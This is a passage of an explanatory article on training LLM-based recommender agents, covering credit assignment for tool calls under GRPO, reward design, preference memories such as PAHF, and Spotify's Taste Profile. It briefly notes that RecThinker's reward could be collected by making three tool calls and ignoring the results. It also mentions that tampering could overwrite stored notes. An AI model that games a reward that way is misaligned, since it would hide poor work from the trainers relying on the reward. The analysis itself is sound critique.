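| Makes an eleventh tool call | −1 | −1.25 |

Every token the model wrote in the first attempt gets 1.31, including those in any pointless profile lookup. If the third attempt ran an excellent search but misread the results, the search still gets −0.64. These errors cancel out over many groups if pointless lookups turn up equally often in good and bad attempts, which is why the method can work.

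The bonus for using a tool can influence training more than its size suggests. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy task put the right product first, four with a tool and four without. The rewards are 1.1 with the tool and 1.0 without, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so standard GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1. This would push the agent strongly towards calling tools on a task where they made no difference.

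Li and colleagues drop any group in which all the rewards are negative, because early in training such groups mostly add noise. This loses a little information, since a group of seven misses and one invalid list could still have taught the agent to keep its lists valid.

### Practising on its own mistakes

The second stage of training focuses on products that the agent finds hard to tell apart. Whenever the agent fails to put the right product first, a program pairs that product with a randomly chosen one that the agent ranked above it, or with any of the ten listed products if the right one is missing. The agent then answers two separate questions, which of the pair the person is more likely to buy and which they are less likely to buy, and can use its tools for both. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with the same rules on format and tool use as before.

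The second question is meant to make the agent work out what is wrong with the tempting product. But some of these products will be false rejections, like the unplayed songs in DPO pairs, because the only evidence against them is that the person bought something else.

### What the training added

Li and colleagues compared AgenticRec with ten other recommenders in four product categories. LLaRA and ReRe, two of the strongest, are language models trained for recommendation, but they have no tools. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the right product ranked first, and the second is how often it ranked in the top ten.

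| System | CDs | Instruments | Office | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5%, 50% | 5%, 50% | 5%, 50% | 5%, 50% |
| SASRec | 5.4%, 46.6% | 18.1%, 63.2% | 16.6%, 58.6% | 15.4%, 53.7% |
| InteRecAgent | 7.8%, 48.6% | 20.6%, 65.2% | 19.1%, 60.6% | 17.8%, 56.0% |
| LLaRA | 23.2%, 72.3% | 25.1%, 68.3% | 24.2%, 65.0% | 27.6%, 73.3% |
| ReRe | 20.7%, 69.0% | 25.8%, 67.7% | 26.0%, 69.6% | 29.2%, 71.0% |
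| AgenticRec | 29.9%, 80.9% | 25.9%, 80.5% | 24.9%, 77.7% | 32.8%, 81.6% |

AgenticRec leads on 19 of the 20 measures in the full comparison. For the top ten, it consistently leads the next best system by 8 to 12 points. Its lead is uneven for first place, where it ties with ReRe on instruments and trails it on office products. The reward probably explains some of this difference. Moving the right product from tenth place off the list lowers the reward by 0.79, while moving it from first to second lowers the reward by 0.37, or 0.47 with the tool bonus.

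SASRec is a weak baseline here. On CDs, it ranks products no better than a random order would, presumably because the data contain only about 2.5 purchases per person. Ranking 20 products is also much easier than searching a whole catalogue.

The ablations show more clearly what the tools and the training each contributed. These are the rates at which the right product came first.

| Version | CDs | Instruments | Office |
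|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 19.1% | 19.7% | 21.5% |
| Untrained, with tools | 23.3% | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Trained, no tools | 23.2% | 23.3% | 22.8% |
| Trained with tools, first stage | 28.4% | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| Trained with tools, both stages | 29.9% | 25.9% | 24.9% |

Giving tools to an untrained model helped it on CDs but slightly hurt its performance on office products. After the first stage of training, the model did better with tools in all three categories, though by only half a point on office products. This is decent evidence that a model has to learn to use tools before it can benefit from them.

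The second stage added 1.2 to 1.7 points. Judging by the dataset sizes, CDs and instruments each had roughly 800 test purchases. At that size, the standard error of a single rate is about 1.5 points, so neither gain is strong evidence alone. The improvement across all three categories is more convincing. But the second stage also added training, and Li and colleagues don't compare it with running the first stage for longer.

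During the first stage, nearly all the well-rewarded attempts soon included a tool call. A top hit earns more if it follows any call, so this pattern doesn't show that the calls helped. *RecThinker* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards tool use even more directly. Its agent gets the full tool reward for three to eight calls, less for fewer or more, and a penalty for none, however good or bad its ranking is. An agent could collect this reward by making three calls and ignoring the results, although the reward has only a tenth of the weight of NDCG.

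RecThinker's results also show why frequency of use is a poor measure of a tool's value. The agent looked up the person's profile on at least 94% of tasks, and removing that tool lowered NDCG@10 by 0.02 to 0.05. It searched a graph of related users and products on only 11% to 15% of tasks, but removing it still lowered NDCG@10 by 0.01 to 0.03. The graph may be very useful on the few tasks that need it. Some of the drop could also be due to chance, since each test set had only 100 people.

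### What AgenticRec's two proofs establish

Li and colleagues offer a proof for each stage of training. The first shows that when GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward, the average direction of the update stays the same and its size is only multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of attempts in the group. For groups of eight, that is 7/8.

The algebra is right, but it covers a simpler method than the one they use. It leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which turned a bonus of 0.1 into a push of ±1. It also leaves out the step that drops groups, and treats the reward as NDCG, although the real reward includes the penalties and the bonus.

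The result does not guarantee accurate credit for individual tool calls, although Li and colleagues claim it does. Updates can point in the right direction on average even though the update from any one group of eight may reward useless calls and penalise good ones.

The second proof concerns the paired questions. It assumes that the model gives each product a hidden score, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If Δ is the right product's score minus the wrong one's, the model answers "which is more likely?" correctly with probability σ(Δ). The probability of answering "which is less likely?" correctly works out to be exactly the same, so the combined loss is

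−log σ(Δ) − log σ(Δ) = 2 log(1 + e^−Δ)

This loss is an upper bound on the ranking error (1 if the wrong product scores higher, otherwise 0), so reducing it is a sensible way to reduce errors. But it equals twice the loss for a single question, so according to this proof, asking in both directions has no benefit beyond that of a higher learning rate.

The proof also uses a different loss from the one used in training. The logistic loss gives the largest gradients on pairs that the model gets badly wrong, whereas GRPO can learn only from answers the model actually produces. If the model picks the right product 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no right answer. The valid attempts in such a group all get the same reward, apart from any penalties, so the model learns nothing about the pair.

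Asking both ways may still help, because a real model doesn't necessarily use the same scores when someone reverses the question. Running the second stage with only one of the questions would test this.

### When good tool calls get the blame

Errors in credit don't always cancel out in practice. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a code tool, using a version of GRPO that counts each attempt's reward once per turn. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model without tools. It kept calling the tool about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

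The paper traces the decline partly to how much of each attempt consists of tool calls. Adding up the credit on all the tool-call tokens in a group gives

C_tool = (Mσ/N) · (m⁺ − m⁻)

M is the number of turns in the group, N is the number of tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The average number of tool-call tokens per turn is m⁺ in right attempts and m⁻ in wrong ones. Tool calls therefore receive negative credit overall whenever wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than right ones, even if most attempts are right.

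For example, suppose three attempts succeed, each with two turns and 20 tool-call tokens, and one fails after four turns and 120 tool-call tokens. The advantages are +0.82 for the successes and −1.22 for the failure. The 60 tool-call tokens in the successful attempts receive a total credit of about +49, and the 120 in the failed attempt receive about −147. Tool calls therefore have a total credit of about −98 before the division by N, even though three of the four attempts succeeded.

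Wrong attempts tend to contain more calls because a failed call often leads to another. Suppose a catalogue search crashes, and the agent tries again and finds the bossa nova but then misreads the results. The successful retry gets the same penalty as everything else in the attempt. Averaging over tokens makes this worse because it gives long attempts more weight. The averaging alone turned the credit on tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of training batches.

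AgenticRec shows no such collapse. Its number of tool calls rose and then levelled off while its recommendations improved. Its tools are simple lookups, which probably crash less often than code the model writes itself.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes three corrections:

- If the average advantage on a group's tool-call tokens is negative, training raises them all by the same amount until the average is zero.
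- It compares the average rewards of attempts with and without tools on the same problem, and adjusts the credit for the decision to call.
- It has the model practise reproducing tool calls from earlier successful attempts.

The first correction alone would protect useless calls as well as useful ones, so the second is needed to discourage calls where answering directly works better. Together, they raised the success rate from 56.8% to 67.2% on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find a product that fits a description.

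### Separate credit for searching, reading and answering

Another approach divides the trajectory into steps and scores each one. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) do this with a method called CARL. They add an output to the language model, called a critic, and train it to predict the chance of final success from what has happened so far. Each step's score is the change in that prediction, except for the last step, whose score is the actual outcome minus the last prediction.

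With invented numbers, the failed dinner playlist might look like this:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | – |
| The search finds suitable bossa nova | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| The agent's notes on the results leave it out | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| The agent plays solo piano and the listener skips it | 0 (the outcome) | −0.3 |

The credits add up to −0.4, the difference between the outcome and the first prediction. The search gets positive credit even though the playlist failed, and the careless reading gets the largest penalty. An unnecessary search would barely change the prediction, so it would get almost no credit.

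On three sets of factual questions that required searching, a 7-billion-parameter model with CARL was 6.7 percentage points more accurate than the best rival trained by reinforcement learning. On questions it could answer from memory, it called tools 53% less often than the rival and was still 9.8 points more accurate.

These questions have definite answers, so success is relatively easy to predict. The formulas would also work with NDCG as the outcome, but one listener's reaction to a song would be harder for a critic to predict. Even on factual questions, accuracy on one of the sets fell by about nine points when the critic was not carefully prepared.

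A critic's prediction also doesn't prove that a step caused the result. Zhang argues that ordinary logs may not be able to prove it either. Suppose a log shows that the agent searched on half its requests and every listener was happy. If something missing from the log determined when the agent searched, there are two opposite explanations. The listeners who got a search might have been unhappy without one, or the others might have been unhappy with one. No calculation from the recorded text, actions and outcomes can show which is true.

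The remedy is to restore the situation as it was before the call, then continue once with the call and once without it. This is fairly easy in AgenticRec because its tools use fixed data. A live service can't return the listener to that point.

### Learning when not to call

Knowing when to skip a tool matters for speed as well as accuracy. Bi, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *WeMusic-Agent*, describe a music agent from Tencent, the Chinese company that owns the messaging app WeChat. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens of text about music, so that it could answer many requests from memory. They then taught it where its knowledge ran out:

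1. They trained one version to answer from memory and another to use search tools.
2. They gave the first version 50,000 real requests, and another language model judged whether its songs were relevant. If at least one song passed, they counted the request as within its knowledge.
3. For requests that failed, they substituted an answer from the version with tools.
4. They trained a single model to imitate the combined answers. It chose correctly between answering and searching 93% of the time on single-turn requests.
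5. They improved the choice with GRPO. For each request, they forced four attempts to start with a tool call and four to answer directly, then later let the model choose for itself.

The forced split in step 5 provides evidence about both choices, even on requests where the model would never have searched.

Bi and colleagues also multiply the reward of any answer that used a tool by 0.8. A search is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the reward before this penalty by more than 25%, for example from 0.7 to above 0.875. AgenticRec creates the opposite incentive by adding a bonus when an answer that used a tool gets a top hit. The better choice depends on what information the model already has. A search is more likely to help a 4-billion-parameter model with no data about similar shoppers than a large model trained on 50 billion tokens about music.

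During training, tool use fell to about 25% of test requests while the average reward rose. Some of that rise is automatic, because the discount for using a tool applied to fewer answers. If the rate of tool use had fallen from 50% to 25% with no change in answer quality, the average reward would still have risen by about 6%.

The test, WeMusic-Bench, contains about 1,300 requests from WeChat search logs and staff who had tried the model. Its designers made some requests harder by adding conditions. For 93% of requests, at least one of the final agent's first five songs was relevant, and its songs had an average relevance of 0.77 out of 1. The agent beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, which had no tools, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the same tools. But the relevance judge and the model that scored personalisation had also supplied the training rewards. MuChator's offline results have the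 same weakness. Bi and colleagues report no live test.

The labels in step 2 also depend on whether a song suits the request, not on whether the listener would enjoy it. The agent may know a lot about bossa nova and answer without checking the profile, which would have shown what records the listener's mother already owns.

### One step instead of a loop

AgenticRec takes 16 to 21 seconds per recommendation on average, of which its tools account for only about 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. The rest is mostly the language model writing out its reasoning. Cutting rounds of reasoning would therefore save far more time than speeding up the tools.

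Spotify's Parallel Fusion Router is faster because it chooses its tools in a single step instead of a loop. If each round of reasoning took four seconds, a loop with four tool calls and a final answer would take about 20 seconds, while a router that chose all four tools at once and merged their results would take about four. Credit assignment would also be simpler, because there is only one decision to judge. To estimate what a tool contributed, a developer could remove its results and rank the rest again.

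But with a single-step router, the result of one call can't influence the next. If a search finds too little, a looping agent can try again, but the router has to plan for that in advance. A service could send most requests through the router and use the loop only for those that return too little.

### Separating the task from the person

All these methods need a final score, and for a recommendation that score has to combine two things. A playlist can be competent, with real songs and a suitable length, and still not suit this listener. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, keep the two apart during training with a method called PARPO. A task reward measures whether the agent did the job properly, and a personal reward estimates how well the result fits the user. Each produces its own advantage, and training uses their weighted sum:

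A_total = w_task · A_task + w_pers · A_pers

If the two rewards were added first, the one that varied more would dominate. For example, if four playlists had task scores between 0 and 1 but personal scores between 0.50 and 0.55, the ranking of their totals would depend almost entirely on the task scores.

The task advantage is the usual GRPO calculation. The personal advantage uses an anchor, which is a running average of this user's past personal rewards, m_u, together with their variance, v_u:

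A_pers = (R_pers − b) / √v_u, where b = max(group average, m_u − γ√v_u)

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose Ana's past rewards average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, γ is 1, and four new playlists score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. GRPO would compare them with their own average of 0.45 and reinforce the best two. PARPO compares them with 0.6, so their advantages are −3, −2, −1 and 0. All four score below Ana's past average, and none gets positive credit.

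According to the paper, the anchor stops the baseline from rising too far above the user's history. But the formula takes the larger of two numbers, which instead stops the baseline from falling too low.

Dividing by the user's historical variation also prevents trivial differences in score from producing large advantages. Two playlists that score 0.70 and 0.71 would get advantages of −1 and +1 from GRPO, but only about −0.05 and +0.05 from PARPO with Ana's figures. A new user has no history, so the anchor starts from whatever the first few attempts happen to score.

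Because PARPO adds the two advantages, a playlist that ignores the dinner request could still receive positive credit overall if it suited the listener's usual tastes well enough. MuChator's reward avoids this risk by multiplying relevance and personalisation.

The main tests used ETAPP, a benchmark of everyday tasks for a personal assistant, and SJAgent, which involves advising merchants on a Chinese shopping platform. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the full system scored 0.771 on ETAPP, compared with 0.741 for the best rival, and 0.811 on SJAgent, compared with 0.763. But on SJAgent's measure of how well the advice matched the merchant's profile, it scored 2.90, almost the same as a rival's 2.89 and far below GPT-4o's 3.89. In a blind comparison on 20 ETAPP tasks, 15 human experts judging on behalf of the users in the tasks rated the system's answers highest on average, especially for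 relevance to the user.

| Version | ETAPP score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.771 |
| Without the learned model of personal preference | 0.760 |
| Separate advantages, no anchors | 0.725 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.723 |
| Without the part of the preference model for personal interests | 0.719 |
| Without stored memory | 0.701 |

Separating the rewards made almost no difference until it was combined with the anchors. The preference model's results are harder to explain. The model has one part for a user's own interests and another for their tendency to follow the crowd, but removing just one part hurt performance more than removing the whole model. A possible reason the parts are unreliable is that the popularity weights meant to make them different appear in the loss formulas only as added constants, which have no effect on what a model learns.

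The largest loss came from removing the memory, which stores what the agent has learned about its users and about how to handle their tasks.

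## How can an agent learn one user's preferences by writing them down?

An agent can also learn about a user without further training, by adding to a memory like PARPO's. A preference memory is a readable record of one user's preferences that the agent consults and revises. When the dinner listener types "less piano, Mum loves bossa nova", the agent can note this and use it the next time the parents visit. The model's weights don't change, so other people's dinner music stays the same and the model keeps everything it had learned.

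A memory can hold both preferences that people state and preferences that a program infers from their behaviour. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also separates topical preferences, such as a liking for bossa nova, from behavioural ones, such as wanting short explanations, which tend to vary less from task to task.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, Princeton and Duke, presents PAHF, a method that learns only from what users say. PAHF starts with an empty memory for each user and fills it with their answers to the agent's questions and their corrections of its mistakes.

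### From a request to a note

PAHF handles each request in four steps:

1. *Retrieve.* A program converts the request and the situation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and finds the notes with the most similar embeddings. A language model condenses them to whatever bears on the task.
2. *Ask.* If the request depends on a preference that the notes don't cover, the agent asks a question. It writes the answer into memory before doing anything else.
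3. *Act.* The agent chooses an action.
4. *Correct.* If the result is wrong, the user says so, and the agent revises its notes.

In symbols, the action is

a_t = π(I_t, O_t, m_t, q_t, f_t)

I_t is the instruction, O_t is what the agent can observe (for example, the available items), m_t is the set of retrieved notes, and q_t and f_t are the question and its answer, if any.

In the paper's running example, an agent serves drinks to a user called Kate. On the first day it has no notes, so it asks what she likes and brings her a Coke. On the second day she is sleepy, and when the agent brings another Coke, she tells it that she prefers tea when she's sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but she has since switched to coffee and corrects it again. The agent could detect that it lacked information on the first day, but on the other two days it had a note that seemed to tell it what to bring,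 so it had no reason to ask.

The agent turns a comment into a note with several more calls to a language model. In one call, the model decides whether the comment is worth keeping by answering yes or no to the question "Does the feedback contain any personalized information?" If the answer is yes, the model summarises the comment in a short note in another call. A program then finds the most similar note already in memory. If the similarity is above a threshold, τ, the model merges the two notes and the result replaces the old one. Otherwise, the agent adds the new note to memory.

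With a threshold of 0.8 and invented similarities, the dinner listener's comments might go like this:

| Comment | Closest existing note | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, that was lovely" | – | – | Nothing kept |
| "Mum loves bossa nova" | Plays loud indie rock | 0.4 | New note: mother loves bossa nova |
| "Mum's gone off bossa nova, it's all fado now" | Mother loves bossa nova | 0.9 | Merged note: mother now prefers fado |

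Discarding the listener's thanks keeps the memory short but loses evidence. A note the listener has confirmed twenty times looks the same as one based on a single remark, and one new comment can overwrite either, whether that comment reflects a lasting change in taste, a bad mood or somebody else's tampering.

Merging notes is also difficult because similar embeddings show that two notes share a topic, not whether they agree. "Loves bossa nova at dinner" and "can't work with bossa nova on" would probably have similar embeddings, and both can be true. The published merging prompt calls for one coherent summary "without redundancy" but includes no rule for conflicts. A separate prompt is used to check whether a comment marks a change, with phrases such as "but now" as signs of one, and "I like X when tired" is treated as an addition.

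One of the published test sessions shows how detail could get lost. The agent's notes recorded that a user, Avery, liked herbal tea in general and iced tea when thirsty. Avery then said that coffee had replaced herbal tea. At the next test, the text retrieved from memory mentioned only coffee. Retrieval may have omitted the iced tea preference because it was irrelevant to that request, or the merge may have deleted it.

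The check on what to keep doesn't cover whose preference a comment describes, either. "Mum loves bossa nova" passes because it contains personal information, and it's then up to the model that writes the note to keep the word "Mum".

### Why an agent needs both questions and corrections

Liang and colleagues support the design with theory about how many mistakes an agent will make. Over *T* rounds, a user's true preferences change at most *K* times. L_t is 1 if the agent's action in round *t* differs from the best one, and 0 otherwise. A round is ambiguous if even the best guess from the agent's information would be wrong with at least some fixed probability ε₀, and γ is the fraction of ambiguous rounds.

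Proposition 1 covers changing preferences when no round is ambiguous (γ = 0). An agent that never uses corrections makes Ω(T) expected errors, which grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds, T. An agent that updates its notes after the first error following each change makes O(K) expected errors, or at most about one for each of the K changes.

The proof imagines a user who wants Coke until some round τ and Sprite from then on, with τ equally likely to be any round. The requests look the same before and after, so the agent can't tell when to switch. By round *t*, the change has happened with probability t/T. Serving Coke is therefore wrong with probability t/T, and serving Sprite is wrong with probability 1 − t/T. The best the agent can do is serve Coke for the first half and Sprite for the second, which still gives an expected number of errors of

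(1/T) Σ_t min(t, T − t) ≈ T/4

That is 250 errors in 1,000 rounds, compared with one error for an agent that takes corrections.

The result applies only to an agent that is certain its notes are still right. An agent that knew a change was coming would be very unsure what to serve around round 500, so those rounds would be ambiguous by the paper's definition and the agent could ask. An agent that asked "Still Coke?" every 50 rounds would ask 20 questions in 1,000 rounds and make about 25 errors after a change, without anyone correcting it. Corrections aren't strictly necessary, though they are more efficient if the user gives them.

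Proposition 2 assumes that preferences are fixed and some rounds are ambiguous. An agent that never asks makes at least ε₀γT errors in expectation, because it gets each ambiguous round wrong with probability at least ε₀. If the agent can ask questions with *m* possible answers, and any answer cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/m of its previous value, then that probability is at most m^−k after *k* questions. The ambiguous rounds then contribute at most γTm^−k errors.

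Theorem 1 adds the two results together. It measures regret, the number of errors beyond those of an oracle that always knows the user's preferences:

R_T = Σ_t (L_t − L_t^oracle)

The oracle never errs, so the regret is just the number of mistakes, and its expected value satisfies

E[R_T] = O(K + γTm^−k)

The agent makes about one mistake each time the user's preferences change, plus some mistakes in ambiguous rounds. Each extra question divides the number of mistakes from ambiguous rounds by *m*.

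Suppose that over 1,000 rounds the user's preferences change three times, 20% of rounds are ambiguous, and the agent asks two four-way questions in each ambiguous round. The changes add 3 errors to the bound and the ambiguous rounds add 0.2 × 1,000 / 4², or 12.5, for a total of 15.5. The constant factor that O notation usually hides is 1 in this proof. The table shows the results for other numbers of questions.

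| Questions per ambiguous round | Errors after changes | Errors on ambiguous rounds | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | 3 | 12.5 | 400 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.1 | 600 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.2 | 1,000 |

The theorem bounds the number of mistakes but not the number of questions, a serious omission for a recommender. Asking two questions instead of one lowers the bound by 37.5 errors but adds 200 questions, or about five per error. Asking three instead of two adds about 21 questions per error. People might accept these rates when buying a refrigerator, but hardly anyone would answer even five questions to avoid having to skip a song. In practice, the agent would probably ask fewer questions over time, since each stored answer can make later rounds unambiguous.

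### Honest answers and exact corrections

The proofs require unusually cooperative users. They must answer truthfully and without mistakes, and correct each of the agent's errors with enough information to identify the right action. There must also always be a question that splits the possibilities evenly enough.

Relaxing these assumptions even slightly increases the number of errors. If each answer in the example had a 5% chance of being wrong, about 20 of the 200 ambiguous rounds would contain at least one wrong answer, already more than the bound of 12.5 errors. Some of those answers would also go into memory and cause errors in later rounds. If the user corrected only one error in ten, the agent would make ten errors on average before learning of each change, so three changes would lead to about 30 errors instead of 3.

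"Less piano" is an imprecise correction, and skipping a track gives the agent even less information. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has only a basic filter for handling inconsistent or mistaken feedback, and suggest that future versions detect conflicts and ask about them.

### The four phases

The researchers built two sets of tasks to test the method, one for a household robot and one for an online shop. The robot exists only in text, and the agent picks one of four written options, such as "pick up the Coke". In the shop, the agent chooses one of three products or buys nothing. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time in either set.

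| | Household | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 | 20 |
| Tasks per user in each phase | 30 | 45 |
| Tasks per phase | 1,200 | 900 |
| Tasks in all four phases | 4,800 | 3,600 |

All the users are simulated. In the main experiment, GPT-4o runs the agent and also plays each user from a written description. The household users have deliberately odd tastes with many exceptions. One of them, Alex, likes black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated. In the shop, a product is right only if every listed feature is acceptable, and many of the wrong products have several attractive features and one unacceptable one. Fixed rules determine whether each purchase is right, and after a mistake the agent learns which feature was wrong. This feedback is less informative than the theory assumes, because knowing that a camera has the wrong lens mount doesn't identify the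 right camera.

The experiment has four phases:

1. The agent starts with an empty memory and goes through the learning tasks several times, with feedback.
2. It does new tasks for the same users, with no feedback, so it has to rely on its notes.
3. The users' preferences change, and the agent repeats the tasks from phase 1. Drowsy Alex now wants an energy drink. In the shop, a feature that someone used to insist on may now be one they reject.
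4. It does new tasks for the changed users, again with no feedback.

Liang and colleagues compare PAHF with an agent that has no memory, one that can only ask beforehand, and one that learns only from corrections. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right in the two tests.

| Agent | Household, phase 2 | Household, phase 4 | Shop, phase 2 | Shop, phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
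| No memory | 32.3 ± 0.4 | 44.8 ± 0.5 | 27.8 ± 0.2 | 27.0 ± 0.4 |
| Questions only | 54.1 ± 1.1 | 35.7 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 0.5 | 56.0 ± 0.7 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 ± 1.5 | 68.3 ± 1.2 | 38.9 ± 0.5 | 66.9 ± 0.8 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 ± 1.7 | 68.8 ± 1.3 | 41.3 ± 0.8 | 70.3 ± 1.1 |

The paper's text gives 67.9% and 70.5% as the household results after the change of preferences, but the main table and a second one in the appendix list those figures under phase 2. The correct figures, from phase 4, are 68.3% and 68.8%. The error matters a little because it inflates the lead from 0.5 to 2.6 points in the situation that PAHF is supposed to handle well.

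If the ± figures are standard errors, as in the paper's graphs, PAHF's lead over corrections alone is clear only in the shop, at 2.4 points before the change and 3.4 after. Most of the accuracy evidently comes from corrections.

The benefit of asking questions shows up during learning. In the first pass through phase 1, the agents that could ask made far fewer mistakes, because the corrections-only agent had to get something wrong before it could learn anything. The paper captures this difference by averaging the error rate over all passes so far. An agent that gets 60%, 40% and then 20% of tasks wrong has an average of 40%, even if it ends up as accurate as an agent that started at 30%. PAHF had the lowest average in both sets of tasks after preferences changed. The paper's other measure of the burden on users is less helpful because it counts the share of tasks with any feedback, so answering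 a quick question counts the same as complaining that the agent chose the wrong washing machine.

Some of the differences between phases have nothing to do with learning. The agent without a memory can't learn, but it still improved from 32.3% to 44.8% in the household, probably because the changed preferences were easier to guess. Inverting an unusual preference, such as wanting herbal tea when drowsy, tends to produce a more common one, such as wanting an energy drink.

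The shop results are harder to explain. Every agent with a memory did much better in phase 4, including the questions-only agent, which gained more than 20 points. Buying nothing may have been the right answer more often in that phase. The agents are told to buy nothing if no product matches their notes, so an agent with outdated notes would often buy nothing, and could be correct without knowing the user's current preferences. The share of tasks in each phase where buying nothing was correct would show whether this happened. Without those figures, it's safer to compare agents within a phase than one agent across phases.

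### Why the agent stops asking

In the household setting, the questions-only agent dropped from 54.1% to 35.7% after preferences changed, and ended up nine percentage points below the agent with no memory.

In phase 1 of the published sessions, Avery asks for a favourite drink. The agent has no note of what that is, so it asks, and Avery answers herbal tea. In phase 3, Avery makes the same request but now wants coffee. The agent retrieves the note about herbal tea, sees nothing ambiguous, and brings herbal tea. Avery's objection would correct the mistake, but this version of the agent doesn't learn from objections, so it brings herbal tea again in phase 4. Liang and colleagues found that the agent rarely asked anything in phase 3, even though it was systematically wrong.

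The prompt makes this almost inevitable. It tells the agent to ask about words such as "favorite", but in one of its worked examples, the agent has a matching note in memory and acts without asking. The example doesn't take the note's age into account. A rule for rechecking old notes might have helped, though it would have led to some unnecessary questions, and the experiment didn't test an agent with such a rule.

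Part of the nine-point gap arose because preferences were easier to guess in phase 4. If the no-memory agent had stayed at its earlier 32.3%, the questions-only agent would still have been slightly ahead. But both agents faced the easier preferences, and the questions-only agent did worse than the one with no memory because it followed its out-of-date notes.

The questions-only agent also scored below the no-memory agent when GPT-4.1 ran the agent, when GPT-4.1 simulated the users, and when the notes were stored in a different kind of database. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, PAHF's household scores rose by about ten points, to 82.3% and 78.8%, so a better model makes better use of the same sort of notes. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably score higher still.

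It's less certain that the results would carry over to real people. When a simulated user's taste changes, the user states both the old preference and the new one, as in "herbal tea used to be my favorite, but now I prefer coffee". A real listener who has tired of bossa nova is more likely to skip a few songs and close the app without explaining why. The agent could also ask at most one question per task, to avoid annoying people, so the experiment didn't test the repeated questions on which the theorem's steep fall in errors depends.

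### A memory that users can read

PAHF's notes are in plain language, so in principle a user could read and correct them. Spotify offers a version of this in its Taste Profile, which shows people a written summary of their listening and lets them respond to it. Spotify announced a beta for paying subscribers in New Zealand in March 2026, and it reached US subscribers aged 18 and over on 23 September, according to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026).

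The summary covers music, podcasts and audiobooks. A box below it, labelled "Tell us more", lets people ask for more or less of something on their Home page, or describe a habit such as training for a marathon. They can edit or delete these notes. Hypebot reports that changes typically appear within a few hours, while Spotify's help page, *Taste Profile*, mentions a few minutes.

The system treats the requests as suggestions and won't apply rules such as "always show" or "never show", so somebody who types "never play piano" may still get some piano. RecBot, by contrast, has a filter for hard constraints such as a price limit.

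Users can't edit the summary directly. As Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Textual User Taste*, a language model generates it from totals of what a person has played, followed and hidden over several spans of time. It has separate fields for music, podcasts, audiobooks and listening rhythms, such as what someone tends to play on weekday mornings. The system keeps a user's note separate from the observed behaviour, so that the model can distinguish what the person said from what it has inferred, and uses the note the next time it generates the summary. Preventing direct edits protects the summary from abusive or nonsensical changes, but a listener who finds a wrong statement can object to it without being able to delete it directly.

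The written profiles contain information about individuals. In one test, a language model ranked five tracks, one of which the user went on to play. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the played track's position in the ranking.

| Profile given to the model | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.776 |
| None | 0.656 |
| Another user's | 0.477 |

A random order would score about 0.457, so the wrong person's profile removed nearly all of the model's ability to pick the right track. In PAHF's household tests, wrong notes also gave worse results than no notes.

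The written profile predicts what people play less well, though, than the behavioural data it is based on. On a larger ranking task, the written profile alone scored 0.937, Spotify's usual numerical description of a user's behaviour scored 0.956, and the two together scored 0.962. In search ranking, NDCG over the top seven results rose by 0.9% with the written profile, 1.7% with the numerical description and 2.2% with both. The main advantage of a written profile is that people can read it and dispute what it says.

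The wording of a request affects how well it works. In a controlled test, adding "more jazz" to a profile moved the recommendations towards jazz. Requests to reduce something, such as "less electronic music", worked less well, and so did adapting to short-term changes. The reduction requests may have been less effective because the test added each request to the profile and recomputed its embedding, and the phrase "less electronic music" is still about electronic music. The dinner listener would probably do better to type "more bossa nova on Sunday evenings" than "less piano". The test measured only whether recommendations moved in the requested direction, not whether anyone liked them better.

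Spotify's other control, which lets users exclude playlists or single tracks from their taste profile, works on the listening record. Exclusion applies to past and future plays and takes effect within 48 hours, though some playlists may not update until the following week. According to Spotify's *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile*, excluded plays have "less impact" on recommendations, but the same page says excluded sleep music won't affect personalised playlists at all, so it's unclear how complete the exclusion is. Excluded plays still count towards total listening time in the end-of-year summary. If someone excludes a playlist but plays one of its songs from elsewhere, such as their liked songs, that play still affects the profile.

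Neither control is described as deleting the listening history. If a listener asks for more bossa nova, plays it for a month and then deletes the request, that month of bossa nova remains in the record Spotify uses to generate the next profile.

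## How can the model be updated without losing what it had learned?

Notes about one listener don't capture shared patterns, such as fans of an indie band recently starting to listen to bossa nova. A model normally learns these patterns from many people's behaviour, and they go out of date. Services therefore also keep updating the model's weights, and each update risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge when a model trains on new data.

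### Why not retrain, or train only on what is new?

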